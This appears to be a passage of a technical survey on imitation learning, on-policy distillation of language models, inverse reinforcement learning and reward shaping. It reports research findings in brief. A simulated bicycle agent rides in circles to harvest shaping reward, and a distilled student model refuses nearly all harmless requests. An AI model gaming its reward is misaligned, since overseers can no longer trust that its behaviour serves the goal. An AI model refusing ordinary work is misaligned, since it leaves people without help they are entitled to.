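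On-policy distillation can also restore skills that a model loses during fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the instruction score to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

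### Where the teacher's scores help and where they mislead

By 2026 several developers, including those of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5, were using on-policy distillation, and researchers began to examine the scores token by token. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) estimated which next tokens led to correct answers by having the student continue many times from each likely choice. They compared the best direction for changing the student's probabilities with the direction of distillation's update, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical).

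On a reading-comprehension test, the average was about 0.03, with a standard deviation above 0.8, so helpful and harmful pushes nearly cancelled out. The small surplus of helpful ones may still add up over many updates, which would fit the good results of 2025. For the larger of two students, the average was 0.058 on attempts that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 on successful ones. A student that is already doing well seems to gain little from further corrections. These figures describe the direction of the pushes, and no student was trained to produce them. In most of the set-ups, the "teacher" was the student model itself with a worked solution in its prompt.

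Some disagreements between teacher and student are only about wording, such as "four" against "4". In 8,192 answers to mathematics problems, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, found that the average gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities was 1.23 for style tokens, such as linking words and formatting, and 0.35 for mathematical tokens. Each style token therefore gets a correction about 3.5 times as strong, on average. But mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, so by a rough multiplication they still accounted for about twice as much of the total correction.

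Fang and colleagues' remedy sets the size of each update from the difference between the student and its own pretrained base model, and uses the teacher only to select which updates to keep. This raised average scores on six mathematics tests by 7.8 to 10.4 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation. However, in their analysis of the initial student, the ratio of style to mathematics fell only from 3.5 to 3.1, so less attention to style may not be the main reason for the gain.

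*ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trains models that use software tools, and avoids the problem of wording by comparing decisions. At each step the student proposes four actions and the teacher three. A student action earns a reward if it does the same thing as one of the teacher's, however either model phrases it. This is closer to the original DAgger, and it works with a teacher that supplies only text. In a test on customer-service tasks, its single-attempt success rate was 0.4 percentage points higher than that of token-by-token distillation. Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs had a lower single-attempt rate than either, but it most often succeeded on all four attempts at a task.

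A more serious weakness appears in long answers, where the teacher has to score text that it would never have written. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. In DAgger's terms, the expert could no longer recover from the learner's mistakes. The test used only very long answers, which probably include many hopeless attempts, so the decline may be smaller in ordinary ones.

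Training showed a similar limit. Li and colleagues got the best results when they capped answers at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With caps of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages. In the 15,000-token runs, the instability began at the ends of answers and spread towards the beginning. By contrast, Armandpour and colleagues found that the scores became slightly more useful later in an answer, but mainly in much shorter texts, where the opening tokens are often boilerplate.

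The choice of divergence can also stall training. Song and Zheng point out that lowering the probability of a bad token does not identify a good replacement. Scoring every possible token does, but reverse KL still multiplies each token's push by the student's current probability for that token. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.8, the student gives it 0.001, and both put the rest on one other token. By Strauss and colleagues' formulas, the push on the neglected token's raw score is about 0.8 under forward KL and 0.008 under reverse KL.

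In one test, a student model had to learn to use programming functions that developers had released after the model came out. Training with forward KL, or with an equal mix of forward and reverse KL, quickly brought the student up to the teacher's rate of naming the right function, while reverse KL alone was much slower. In mathematics, where the students already had some skill, reverse KL did as well or better, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher. This is probably because reverse KL favours solutions that the student is able to produce.

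Counting later tokens in each token's score can cause a different failure. Strauss and colleagues trained a student this way on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The student then refused nearly all the harmless ones, although its teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they leave few later tokens on which student and teacher can differ. Scoring each token separately avoided the problem.

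Even a teacher whose scores are informative can fail to improve the student. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter teacher gave no improvement, while a slightly weaker 1.5-billion-parameter teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and the student. The larger teacher's scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones just as well as the smaller teacher's did. However, the student's and teacher's lists of likely next tokens grew steadily more alike only in the successful run. Li and colleagues suggest that the changes that the larger teacher's scores made to the student partly cancelled out, though they have not tested this directly.

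In another pair of models, whose reasoning styles did not match, the student was first fine-tuned on 200,000 answers written by the teacher and then trained with on-policy distillation. This gave a clearly better final result than on-policy distillation alone, although the student also received more training in total. DAgger also begins by training on the expert's own demonstrations.

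## Should a learner copy actions or infer the purpose behind them?

Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning by watching. In *imitation*, the observer copies the demonstrator's movements. In *emulation*, the observer learns what the demonstrator achieved, or how the objects behave, and reaches the same result in its own way. David Wood coined the term *emulation* in 1988, and Michael Tomasello soon used it to explain an experiment with young chimpanzees. After watching another chimpanzee get food with a tool, they learned that the tool could get food but did not copy how the other animal used it.

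Imitation works well when the movement itself matters, or when the learner cannot tell which parts of it matter. Emulation works better when the learner's body or surroundings differ from the demonstrator's, but the learner then has to find its own way to reach the goal. Robots use both approaches. Osa and colleagues describe one that learned the motions for tying a knot directly from a person, and contrast it with a four-legged robot that learned a cost function for footsteps, which let it plan a path over new terrain.

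Behaviour cloning is imitation in the psychologists' sense. The closest counterpart to emulation is *inverse reinforcement learning*.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, rather than a policy that earns a given reward. The learner then works out its own policy for that reward, by planning or by trial and error. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* that practising by trial and error teaches the learner to recover from mistakes. But the learner usually has to alternate many times between estimating the reward and training a policy, which is slow, and practice can be dangerous in a car or an aircraft.

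The problem also has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any recording. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes nothing either. A subtler change is *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The robot gains points for entering a high-value state and loses them again on leaving, so the additions cancel over a whole run and the best policy stays the same.

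A common way to narrow the choice is the *maximum-entropy* method. It assumes that the expert usually picks good routes but sometimes picks worse ones, with probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

Here τ is a complete route, R(τ) is its total reward, and the sum runs over all possible routes τ′. One extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because under that reward the expert would take every route equally often.

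In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as travel time. The learner adjusts the weights until its predicted average for each feature equals the expert's. Many probability distributions would reproduce those averages. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than the averages require. When actions have random results, researchers use a variant called maximum causal entropy.

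### Three routes to a shelf

Suppose the warehouse robot watches a driver make 100 trips from the loading dock to the same shelf. It considers two features, travel time and whether the route passes among people at work. With invented numbers:

| Route | Minutes | People at work | Driver's trips | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central aisle | 3 | No | 80 | −2.5 |
| Outer loop | 5 | No | 15 | −4.2 |
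| Packing area | 4 | Yes | 5 | −5.3 |

Under the maximum-entropy formula, the difference in reward between two routes is the logarithm of the ratio of their trip counts. The central aisle's reward is log(80/15) ≈ 1.67 higher than the outer loop's. The aisle is two minutes faster, so each extra minute lowers the reward by about 0.84. The aisle's reward is log(80/5) ≈ 2.77 higher than that of the route through the packing area. That route takes one minute longer, which accounts for 0.84 of the difference, and passing among people accounts for the other 1.94.

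Now suppose a fallen rack blocks the central aisle. A cloned policy was trained only with the aisle clear, so it may well keep turning into the aisle on about 80% of trips. A robot with the inferred reward and an updated map replans and takes the outer loop.

A developer could patch the clone to skip blocked routes and choose between the others in the same proportions as the driver, so that it also favours the outer loop. But if the rack falls at night, when nobody is packing, going through the packing area loses only 3.3 points, and the robot with the inferred reward goes that way. The patched clone still takes the loop on three trips out of four, because it has copied the driver's habit without the reason for it.

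The inferred reason could also be wrong. If the driver was really avoiding a weak floor, and the robot's features don't include floor strength, the robot will drive onto it at night. The patched clone would do this less often. An inferred purpose lets a learner go further beyond its demonstrations, so a mistaken one can do more damage.

### Matching the expert without a reward

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, lies between cloning and inferring a reward. It works like this:

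1. The learner acts, and the system records its pairs of states and actions.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to estimate D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the expert and not from the learner.
3. The learner trains by reinforcement learning with −log(1 − D) as its reward.
4. The system repeats these steps with the new policy.

Suppose a state-action pair makes up 4% of the expert's data and 1% of the learner's. The best estimate of D is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, which gives a reward of 1.61. If the percentages are swapped, D is 0.2 and the reward is 0.22. The learner is therefore encouraged to produce more of the pairs that it produces less often than the expert. Ideally, training ends when D is 0.5 everywhere and the learner visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, in the same proportions. The reward also encourages the learner to return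 to states that appear in the expert's data, which cloning does not do.

By then, however, the discriminator gives every pair the same score, so the score contains no information about what the expert wanted. The robot can't use it to choose a detour around a fallen rack. Training is also often unstable. Zare and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, soft Q imitation learning, which gives a fixed reward of 1 for demonstrated steps and 0 for all others. It did better than simple cloning even with few demonstrations.

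### When the human is biased

The maximum-entropy formula treats the expert's mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a driver always takes a slow route past the coffee machine, he may enjoy the detour, or he may wrongly believe it is faster. A learner that assumes mistakes are random will conclude he enjoys the detour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching can settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The person's policy is then π = p(R). Even a learner that knows π perfectly can explain it in absurd ways:

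- The person wants nothing (R is zero everywhere), and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses a point whenever they do what π prescribes, and the planner always picks the worst option.

When several explanations fit a person's behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a reward, which represents what the person wants, paired with a planner, which turns that reward into actions. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any correct explanation contains enough information to compute the person's policy, and each absurd one needs only that policy and a few extra lines of code, so no correct explanation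 can be much shorter than the absurd ones. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, and it leaves the behavior unchanged. Simplicity therefore cannot be used to distinguish a person who pursues a goal fairly well from one who wants the opposite and is terrible at getting it.

They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot get these beliefs from behaviour alone.

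One objection is that the same reasoning seems to imply that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the starting conditions of the universe, yet physicists do separate them. The argument may therefore have a gap, but finding one doesn't supply a way to identify someone's preferences. Another objection is that people may not have a single reward in their heads to discover, but that would make the learner's task harder, if anything. The weakest step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They support it by noting that real biases are untidy. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine.

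The most practical reply is to accept the conclusion and supply the assumptions. People often agree about when someone else is making a mistake, so they must already share some assumptions. The problem matters when the learner has to act for the person in a new situation. It matters less if the learner only has to reproduce the behaviour, since every explanation on the list predicts that behaviour perfectly.

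*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error that mistaken assumptions cause in the inferred reward, on a scale from 0, where the reward ranks all policies correctly, to 1, where it ranks them in reverse. If the learner is wrong about how random the person's choices are, the ranking is unaffected. But if it is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or about how actions change the state, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

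Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. The additions cancel only if the learner uses the correct discount factor, γ. If it assumes 0.95 and the true value is 0.94, each step leaves an uncancelled 0.01 × Φ(s′). With Φ = 1,000 for the loading dock, that is 10 points for every step spent there, enough to outweigh a delivery bonus. Under the assumed γ, this distorted reward fits the recordings as well as the sensible one does.

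These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that limiting the rewards the learner considers could avoid some of them. Their longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors, but better models reduced them. It also cites an attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases from data, which ran into serious practical difficulties. Standard methods still assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, although psychologists have evidence against both assumptions.

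### Copying the wrong cue

A learner can also go wrong by misjudging what the expert was reacting to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network's images have the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but the first mistakes the light, an effect of braking, for its cause, so on the road it brakes only when the light is already on.

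This is called *causal confusion*, and it can make a learner perform worse when it has more information. Ordinary tests don't detect it because the light and the braking also occur together in held-out recordings. They stop occurring together only when the learner is in control, because the light then depends on the learner's own braking.

In several simulated tasks, De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. In the video game Pong, the learner with this extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it covered only 54% of the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

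A learner is especially likely to rely on past actions, because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Robots that need memory, like those in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, face a dilemma, because a longer memory also gives them more chances to copy their own last action.

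De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as a remedy. They train one network to act with any subset of the input variables hidden. Then they find out which subset works best, either by asking the expert about states where versions of the network disagree or by letting the versions act and comparing their rewards. With n variables there are 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 variables give about a million. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) criticises the method for this exponential growth.

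Later methods try to use evidence that is easier to collect. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state of a task to find variables that can safely be hidden from the learner, without needing a reward or further questions to the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator was looking to help the learner ignore irrelevant parts of an image, but it is not designed for the copycat problem.

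Large modern models still make this kind of mistake. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In training, every demonstration of packing a fast-food order began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one of them first. When a test began with only one burger, the models skipped it and went straight for the fries. They had learned to treat "one burger left" as a sign that the first step was done.

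*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) still described such shortcuts in self-driving as an open problem. Even if having a model reason in words improves its ordinary driving scores, those scores cannot show whether the improvement comes from causal reasoning or from a new shortcut in the language.

Inferring a reward does not prevent causal confusion either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which learners inferred a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of attempts. The learners relied on misleading features even when they had many comparisons to learn from.

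### Experts who know more than the learner

Sometimes the cause of the expert's action is missing from the recordings. Suppose the driver hears over the radio which of two aisles is blocked. The robot has no radio, so it sees her turn left on some days and right on others for no visible reason. The best it can do by copying her is to turn each way as often as she does, which often takes it into the blocked aisle. It should instead drive up and look, but the driver never demonstrates this because she already knows which aisle is blocked.

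*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden factors that the expert can observe, like the radio message, from those that nobody observes, like a gust of wind that disturbs the recorded actions. A learner can partly infer the radio message from the history of the run, but the gust only adds misleading correlations.

Developers often deliberately give the teacher more information than the student. They train a teacher program in simulation with full knowledge of every object, then have a robot with only a camera copy it. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) notes that two situations that need different actions can then look identical to the student. Its method gives the student a memory of past observations and a plan made before the task begins.

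Another solution is to hide information from the expert. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people steer a robot arm to insert pegs into holes of matching shapes. Some demonstrators saw the full camera image, while others saw it with random noise or with the hole masked out. The robot's training data always contained the full image. Trained on a square and a star, it then tried two new shapes:

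| Demonstrator's view | Demonstrator's success | Robot, plus shape | Robot, ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Demonstrators who could not see the hole had to feel their way in, which works for any shape. Too much noise ruined the demonstrations. In a maze game, blindfolded players took about 52 steps per maze, compared with about 29 for ordinary players. Giving the learner extra ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps did not close the performance gap on new mazes.

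Zisselman and colleagues also proved that the error from moving to new tasks grows at most as √(I/m), where I is the amount of information about the task that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter therefore lowers this bound as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks, provided that the demonstrator can still succeed. How much information to hide from the demonstrator depends on the task, and they have no general rule for choosing the amount.

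### Teaching a language model facts it does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can create the same gap. A person who writes "The composer was born in Graz" as an example answer knows the fact or has looked it up. If the model has never encountered the fact, it can memorise the sentence, but it may also learn to name a plausible city whenever someone asks about a birthplace. Confident false answers are usually called *hallucinations*.

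*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to unfamiliar examples in its training data. Changing those answers to "I don't know" can therefore train the model to respond that way to unfamiliar questions. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and that they make more mistakes about facts they knew before once they have learned the new ones.

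Newer experiments suggest those lost facts have a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned models on 8,000 questions they could already answer and 8,000 they could not. Accuracy on other questions the models could answer before fine-tuning rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the new facts. It did not fall when the training data left out the unknown facts.

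Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. The two drops should have been similar if the model was just learning to guess. Names that were part realistic and part code fell in between. New facts seem to overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

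This does not rule out learned guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right. Guessing matters most on questions the model could never answer, which the study of unfamiliar examples examined. Other parts of training encourage guessing too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

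To protect old facts, Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model briefly on questions it could answer and saved a copy. They then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's probabilities while it learned the new facts. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. To discourage guessing, developers have to find out what the model knows before they write its examples. Kaplan and colleagues asked each question 20 times, with different sample questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as known only if the model was consistently right.

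## How can an agent use advice while still learning for itself?

An agent that receives rewards as well as advice can try a suggestion, observe the result and abandon the suggestion if it turns out badly. How easily it can do so depends on which part of its learning the advice affects.

Many agents learn by estimating Q(s, a), the total reward they can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. *Q-learning*, the best-known method of this kind, adjusts its estimate after every action:

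Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the adjustment. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It acts at random on a small share of steps, say 5%, in case its estimates are wrong.

Advice can change the reward, the value estimates, the choice of action, or the input the agent uses to make that choice. Najar and Chetouani sort methods for using human advice in much the same way.

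### Adding rewards for progress

A designer can reward the agent for apparent progress as well as for success. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and added a reward for riding towards it. The extra reward can speed up learning, but at one point the agent began riding in circles. It earned rewards on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

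Potential shaping, which makes rewards hard to infer from behaviour, prevents this problem. Here the designer chooses each state's potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the shelf. Over a whole run, the added terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), discounted like other rewards, come to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴴΦ(s_end) − Φ(s₁)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If Φ is zero at the end of the task, the total is −Φ(s₁), whatever the robot does. By the same reasoning, the true value of every action in a state s falls by Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

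Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some task.

In 2003, Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner that doesn't get them but whose initial value estimates are higher by Φ(s). The advice therefore works like a first guess that the learner can revise with experience.

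### Learning from praise and blame

Most people would find it easier to tell a robot "good" or "bad" than to work out a potential for every state. TAMER, a method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, learns to predict these judgements:

1. The robot acts while a person watches and signals approval or disapproval.
2. The system assigns each signal to the actions of the last few moments, because people take time to react.
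3. A model H(s, a) learns to predict the signal that the person would give for each action.
4. The robot takes the action with the highest prediction.

H takes the place of the Q-values but does not add up future rewards, because TAMER assumes that a person who approves of a turn has already considered where it leads. In basic TAMER, the robot has no other reward, so it also learns any mistake the teacher makes consistently. Later versions combine H with an ordinary reward.

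Treating praise as an ordinary reward would cause two problems. First, as in the bicycle example, a robot praised for each step of a task can go round in circles to collect more praise. Second, trainers' feedback changes with the learner's behaviour. In 2017, James MacGlashan and colleagues found that whether trainers gave positive or negative feedback for a decision depended on the learner's policy at the time. They designed a method called COACH to account for this.

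COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the average value of the learner's actions in that state under its current policy. Suppose the right exit at a junction is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. When the robot chooses correctly 20% of the time, V is 2 and the right exit has an advantage of 8. Once it chooses correctly 90% of the time, V is 9 and the advantage is only 1. A learner that took the praise for a reward would conclude that the right exit had become much less valuable.

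COACH adjusts the policy directly with each signal, raising the probability of a praised action in proportion to the praise. When praise fades, the policy stops changing, whereas in TAMER fading praise lowers H and can undo a good habit. The advantage averages zero over the learner's own choices (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × −9 = 0), so a robot gains no net praise by repeating its current behavior. Real feedback only roughly matches the advantage, and some supervisors will praise a good delivery every time.

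*Policy shaping*, which Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats feedback as evidence about which action is best. Let C be the probability that a single judgement is correct. If exactly one of two actions is right, and the teacher has approved of "left" d more times than they have disapproved of it, the feedback favours "left" by odds of

[C / (1 − C)]ᵈ to 1

With C = 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds in favour of the approved action by 4, so three approvals give 64 to 1. The robot multiplies these odds by the odds it works out from its own rewards. If the teacher was wrong, the robot starts to prefer the action "right" once the odds from its own rewards favour that action by more than 64 to 1.

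### Advice as part of the input

An agent can also receive an instruction such as "left at the pillar" alongside its camera image, but it must first learn what the words mean. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* describes a method in which the agent learns this by practising tasks where following the advice earns reward. A teacher then gives it advice on new tasks, and the agent trains a policy that reproduces the advised behaviour without the advice. In puzzles, navigation and simulated walking, agents learned new skills this way with much less human supervision than standard reinforcement learning needed, and often less than imitation learning.

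### Teaching on a budget

When one program teaches another, the simplest advice is a suggested action. Teacher and student need a shared set of actions, but they can have different sensors and learning methods. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied teachers that had already learned the task but could make only a limited number of suggestions, which the student had to follow. They limited the number because human students have limited patience and some systems have limited communication.

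To decide where a suggestion matters, Torrey and Taylor measure the importance of a state by the gap between the teacher's values for its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose a teacher can give only one suggestion to a robot that will pass junction A and then junction B. The four exits at A are worth 10, 9, 8 and 7 points, so the importance is I = 3. At B, one exit is worth 10 and the other, which leads off a loading ramp, is worth −20, so I = 30. A robot that chooses at random gets 8.5 on average at A and −5 at B, so advice is worth 1.5 points at A and 15 at B. A teacher that advises as early as possible would use its suggestion at A, while one that waits for an importance of at least 10 would save it for B.

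Importance does not take account of what the student already knows. If the robot already picks the safe exit at B 95% of the time, advice there gains only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, the same as at A. Other methods try to find out whether the student is about to go wrong:

| Method | When the student gets advice | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first states it meets, until the budget runs out | Nothing further |
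| Importance advising | When I(s) reaches a threshold | The teacher's Q-values and a good threshold |
| Mistake correcting | When the state is important and the student has announced a wrong action | An announcement before every action |
| Predictive advising | When the state is important and the teacher predicts a wrong action | A model of the student, retrained as it learns |
| Student-initiated advising | When the student finds the state new or is unsure | A reliable measure of novelty or doubt |

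Torrey and Taylor compared the four teacher-led methods in the video game Pac-Man, where a player eats pellets in a maze and avoids four ghosts. Random play scores about 250 points, while their better teachers averaged 3,800. Each of these teachers could give up to 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one good game. The students practised for 1,000 games, with at least 30 trials per method, and took their tests without advice.

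When student and teacher described the game in the same detailed way, early advising was not significantly better than no advice. Importance advising did slightly better, predictive advising did better still, and mistake correcting did best. The best mistake-correcting teacher spread its suggestions over about 100 games. Students with a cruder description of the game had a simpler policy to learn. They benefited greatly from early advising, and for them predictive advising did as well as mistake correcting. In another test, students with the detailed description overtook teachers with the cruder one.

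The comparison favors the methods that use importance over early advising, which has no threshold to tune. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, which a teacher could not know in advance.

Mistake correcting is also hard to use outside a simulation. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) point out that a human player receiving hints cannot announce every move beforehand. They also describe how correct advice can mislead, because the teacher's Q-values estimate how good an action is if the student then acts as the teacher would. For example, a skilled driver may recommend a narrow shortcut because she can reverse out of it, but a robot that cannot reverse well should take the longer route.

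If the student decides when to ask for advice, the teacher does not have to watch all the time. But a student usually becomes less uncertain as it practises, whether or not it has learned the right thing. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, note that if the teacher is absent at the start, the student may settle into a poor policy and then not ask when the teacher returns. Their student judges how novel a state is by comparing it only with states in which it has already received advice. It did about as well as the best existing methods in ordinary conditions and clearly better where those methods tend to fail.

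Early advising remains surprisingly hard to beat when the student is a deep neural network. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons. The first experiences strongly affect what such a network learns, and following the teacher for many steps in a row takes the student to important states it would rarely reach alone. Their student learned to imitate the advice it received and reused it in similar states, which improved learning in three Atari games. Sahir, İlhan and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also had the student ask for advice based on its own uncertainty, but to their surprise this did not outperform the existing reuse method.

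### When the advice is wrong

| Form of advice | What can correct a mistake | When the mistake lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | The agent's ordinary experience | If the agent stops exploring |
| Any other added reward | A change to the reward itself | As long as the agent receives the reward |
| TAMER or COACH alone | Different feedback | If the teacher never notices |
| Policy shaping | Strong enough evidence from rewards | If C is set to 1, or wrong judgements keep arriving faster than contrary evidence |
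| A limited number of suggested actions | Practice after the budget runs out | If the agent stops exploring |
| Advice distillation | Later practice with a reward | If training ends with the copied policy |

The direction of a mistake affects how long it takes to correct. Suppose advice leaves the robot's estimate for one action 10 points too high, and α is 0.1. If the correct value stays fixed, each try removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 tries to bring the error below 1 point. The robot makes those tries quickly because the high estimate leads it to choose the action often.

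If the estimate is 10 points too low, the robot avoids the action. If it chooses randomly among four actions on 5% of steps, it tries the avoided action about once in 80 visits, so 22 tries take about 1,760 visits. Advice against a good action can therefore do more lasting damage than advice to take a bad one.

Zhan and Taylor (2015), in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, proved that a finite number of suggestions, however bad, cannot change what Q-learning finally learns in a task with finitely many states and actions. Q-learning reaches the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable rate. After the advice runs out, the agent still has an unlimited number of choices to make for itself. Good advice can therefore only speed up learning, not improve the final result. The proof does not cover mistakes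 that the agent cannot undo, since these may stop it from returning to some states.

Zhan and Taylor then tested good and bad teachers on a line of 50 positions, where the student had to walk from the left end to the right and lost a point per step. Each teacher gave 1,000 suggestions. The averages over 300 trials were:

| Teacher | Points in the final run | Points over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | −54.0 | −29,007 |
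| Random | −54.6 | −41,671 |
| Always wrong | −54.3 | −43,965 |
| None | −54.1 | −42,355 |

All the students ended up equally good. The perfect teacher saved its student about 13,300 steps, while the worst one added only about 1,600, or 1.6 steps per suggestion. In this task, a wrong move takes one step to make and at most one to undo. In Pac-Man, a wrong move can end the game, but 1,000 of the worst possible suggestions lowered the total score by only about 3%, while good ones raised it by about 7%.

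### Language models as advisers

A language model can suggest actions in a task that has no trained teacher, but its suggestions cost money and are often wrong. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that involving a model directly in training is too expensive for complex tasks.

An agent that follows all the advice it gets can also do worse than one that gets none. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) used two small Qwen2.5 models to advise an agent that was learning to walk to a named object in a simulated room. Over 60 practice runs, the agent's average score was 0.093 without advice and 0.056 when it asked the smaller model at every step, about 3,400 times in all. The score was lower with advice because the advice kept overriding a policy that was already improving on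 its own.

Their own system asks only when it predicts that an answer will be useful enough to justify the question. It scored 0.122 with about 75 questions. In a second, similar task, it gave no benefit. When another agent asked the same number of questions, all of them early, the two scores were statistically indistinguishable. Most of the gain seems to have come from asking less often, and choosing when to ask added little that the experiment could detect. The advantage over an agent without advice also shrank with practice, and after 500 runs it was no longer significant.

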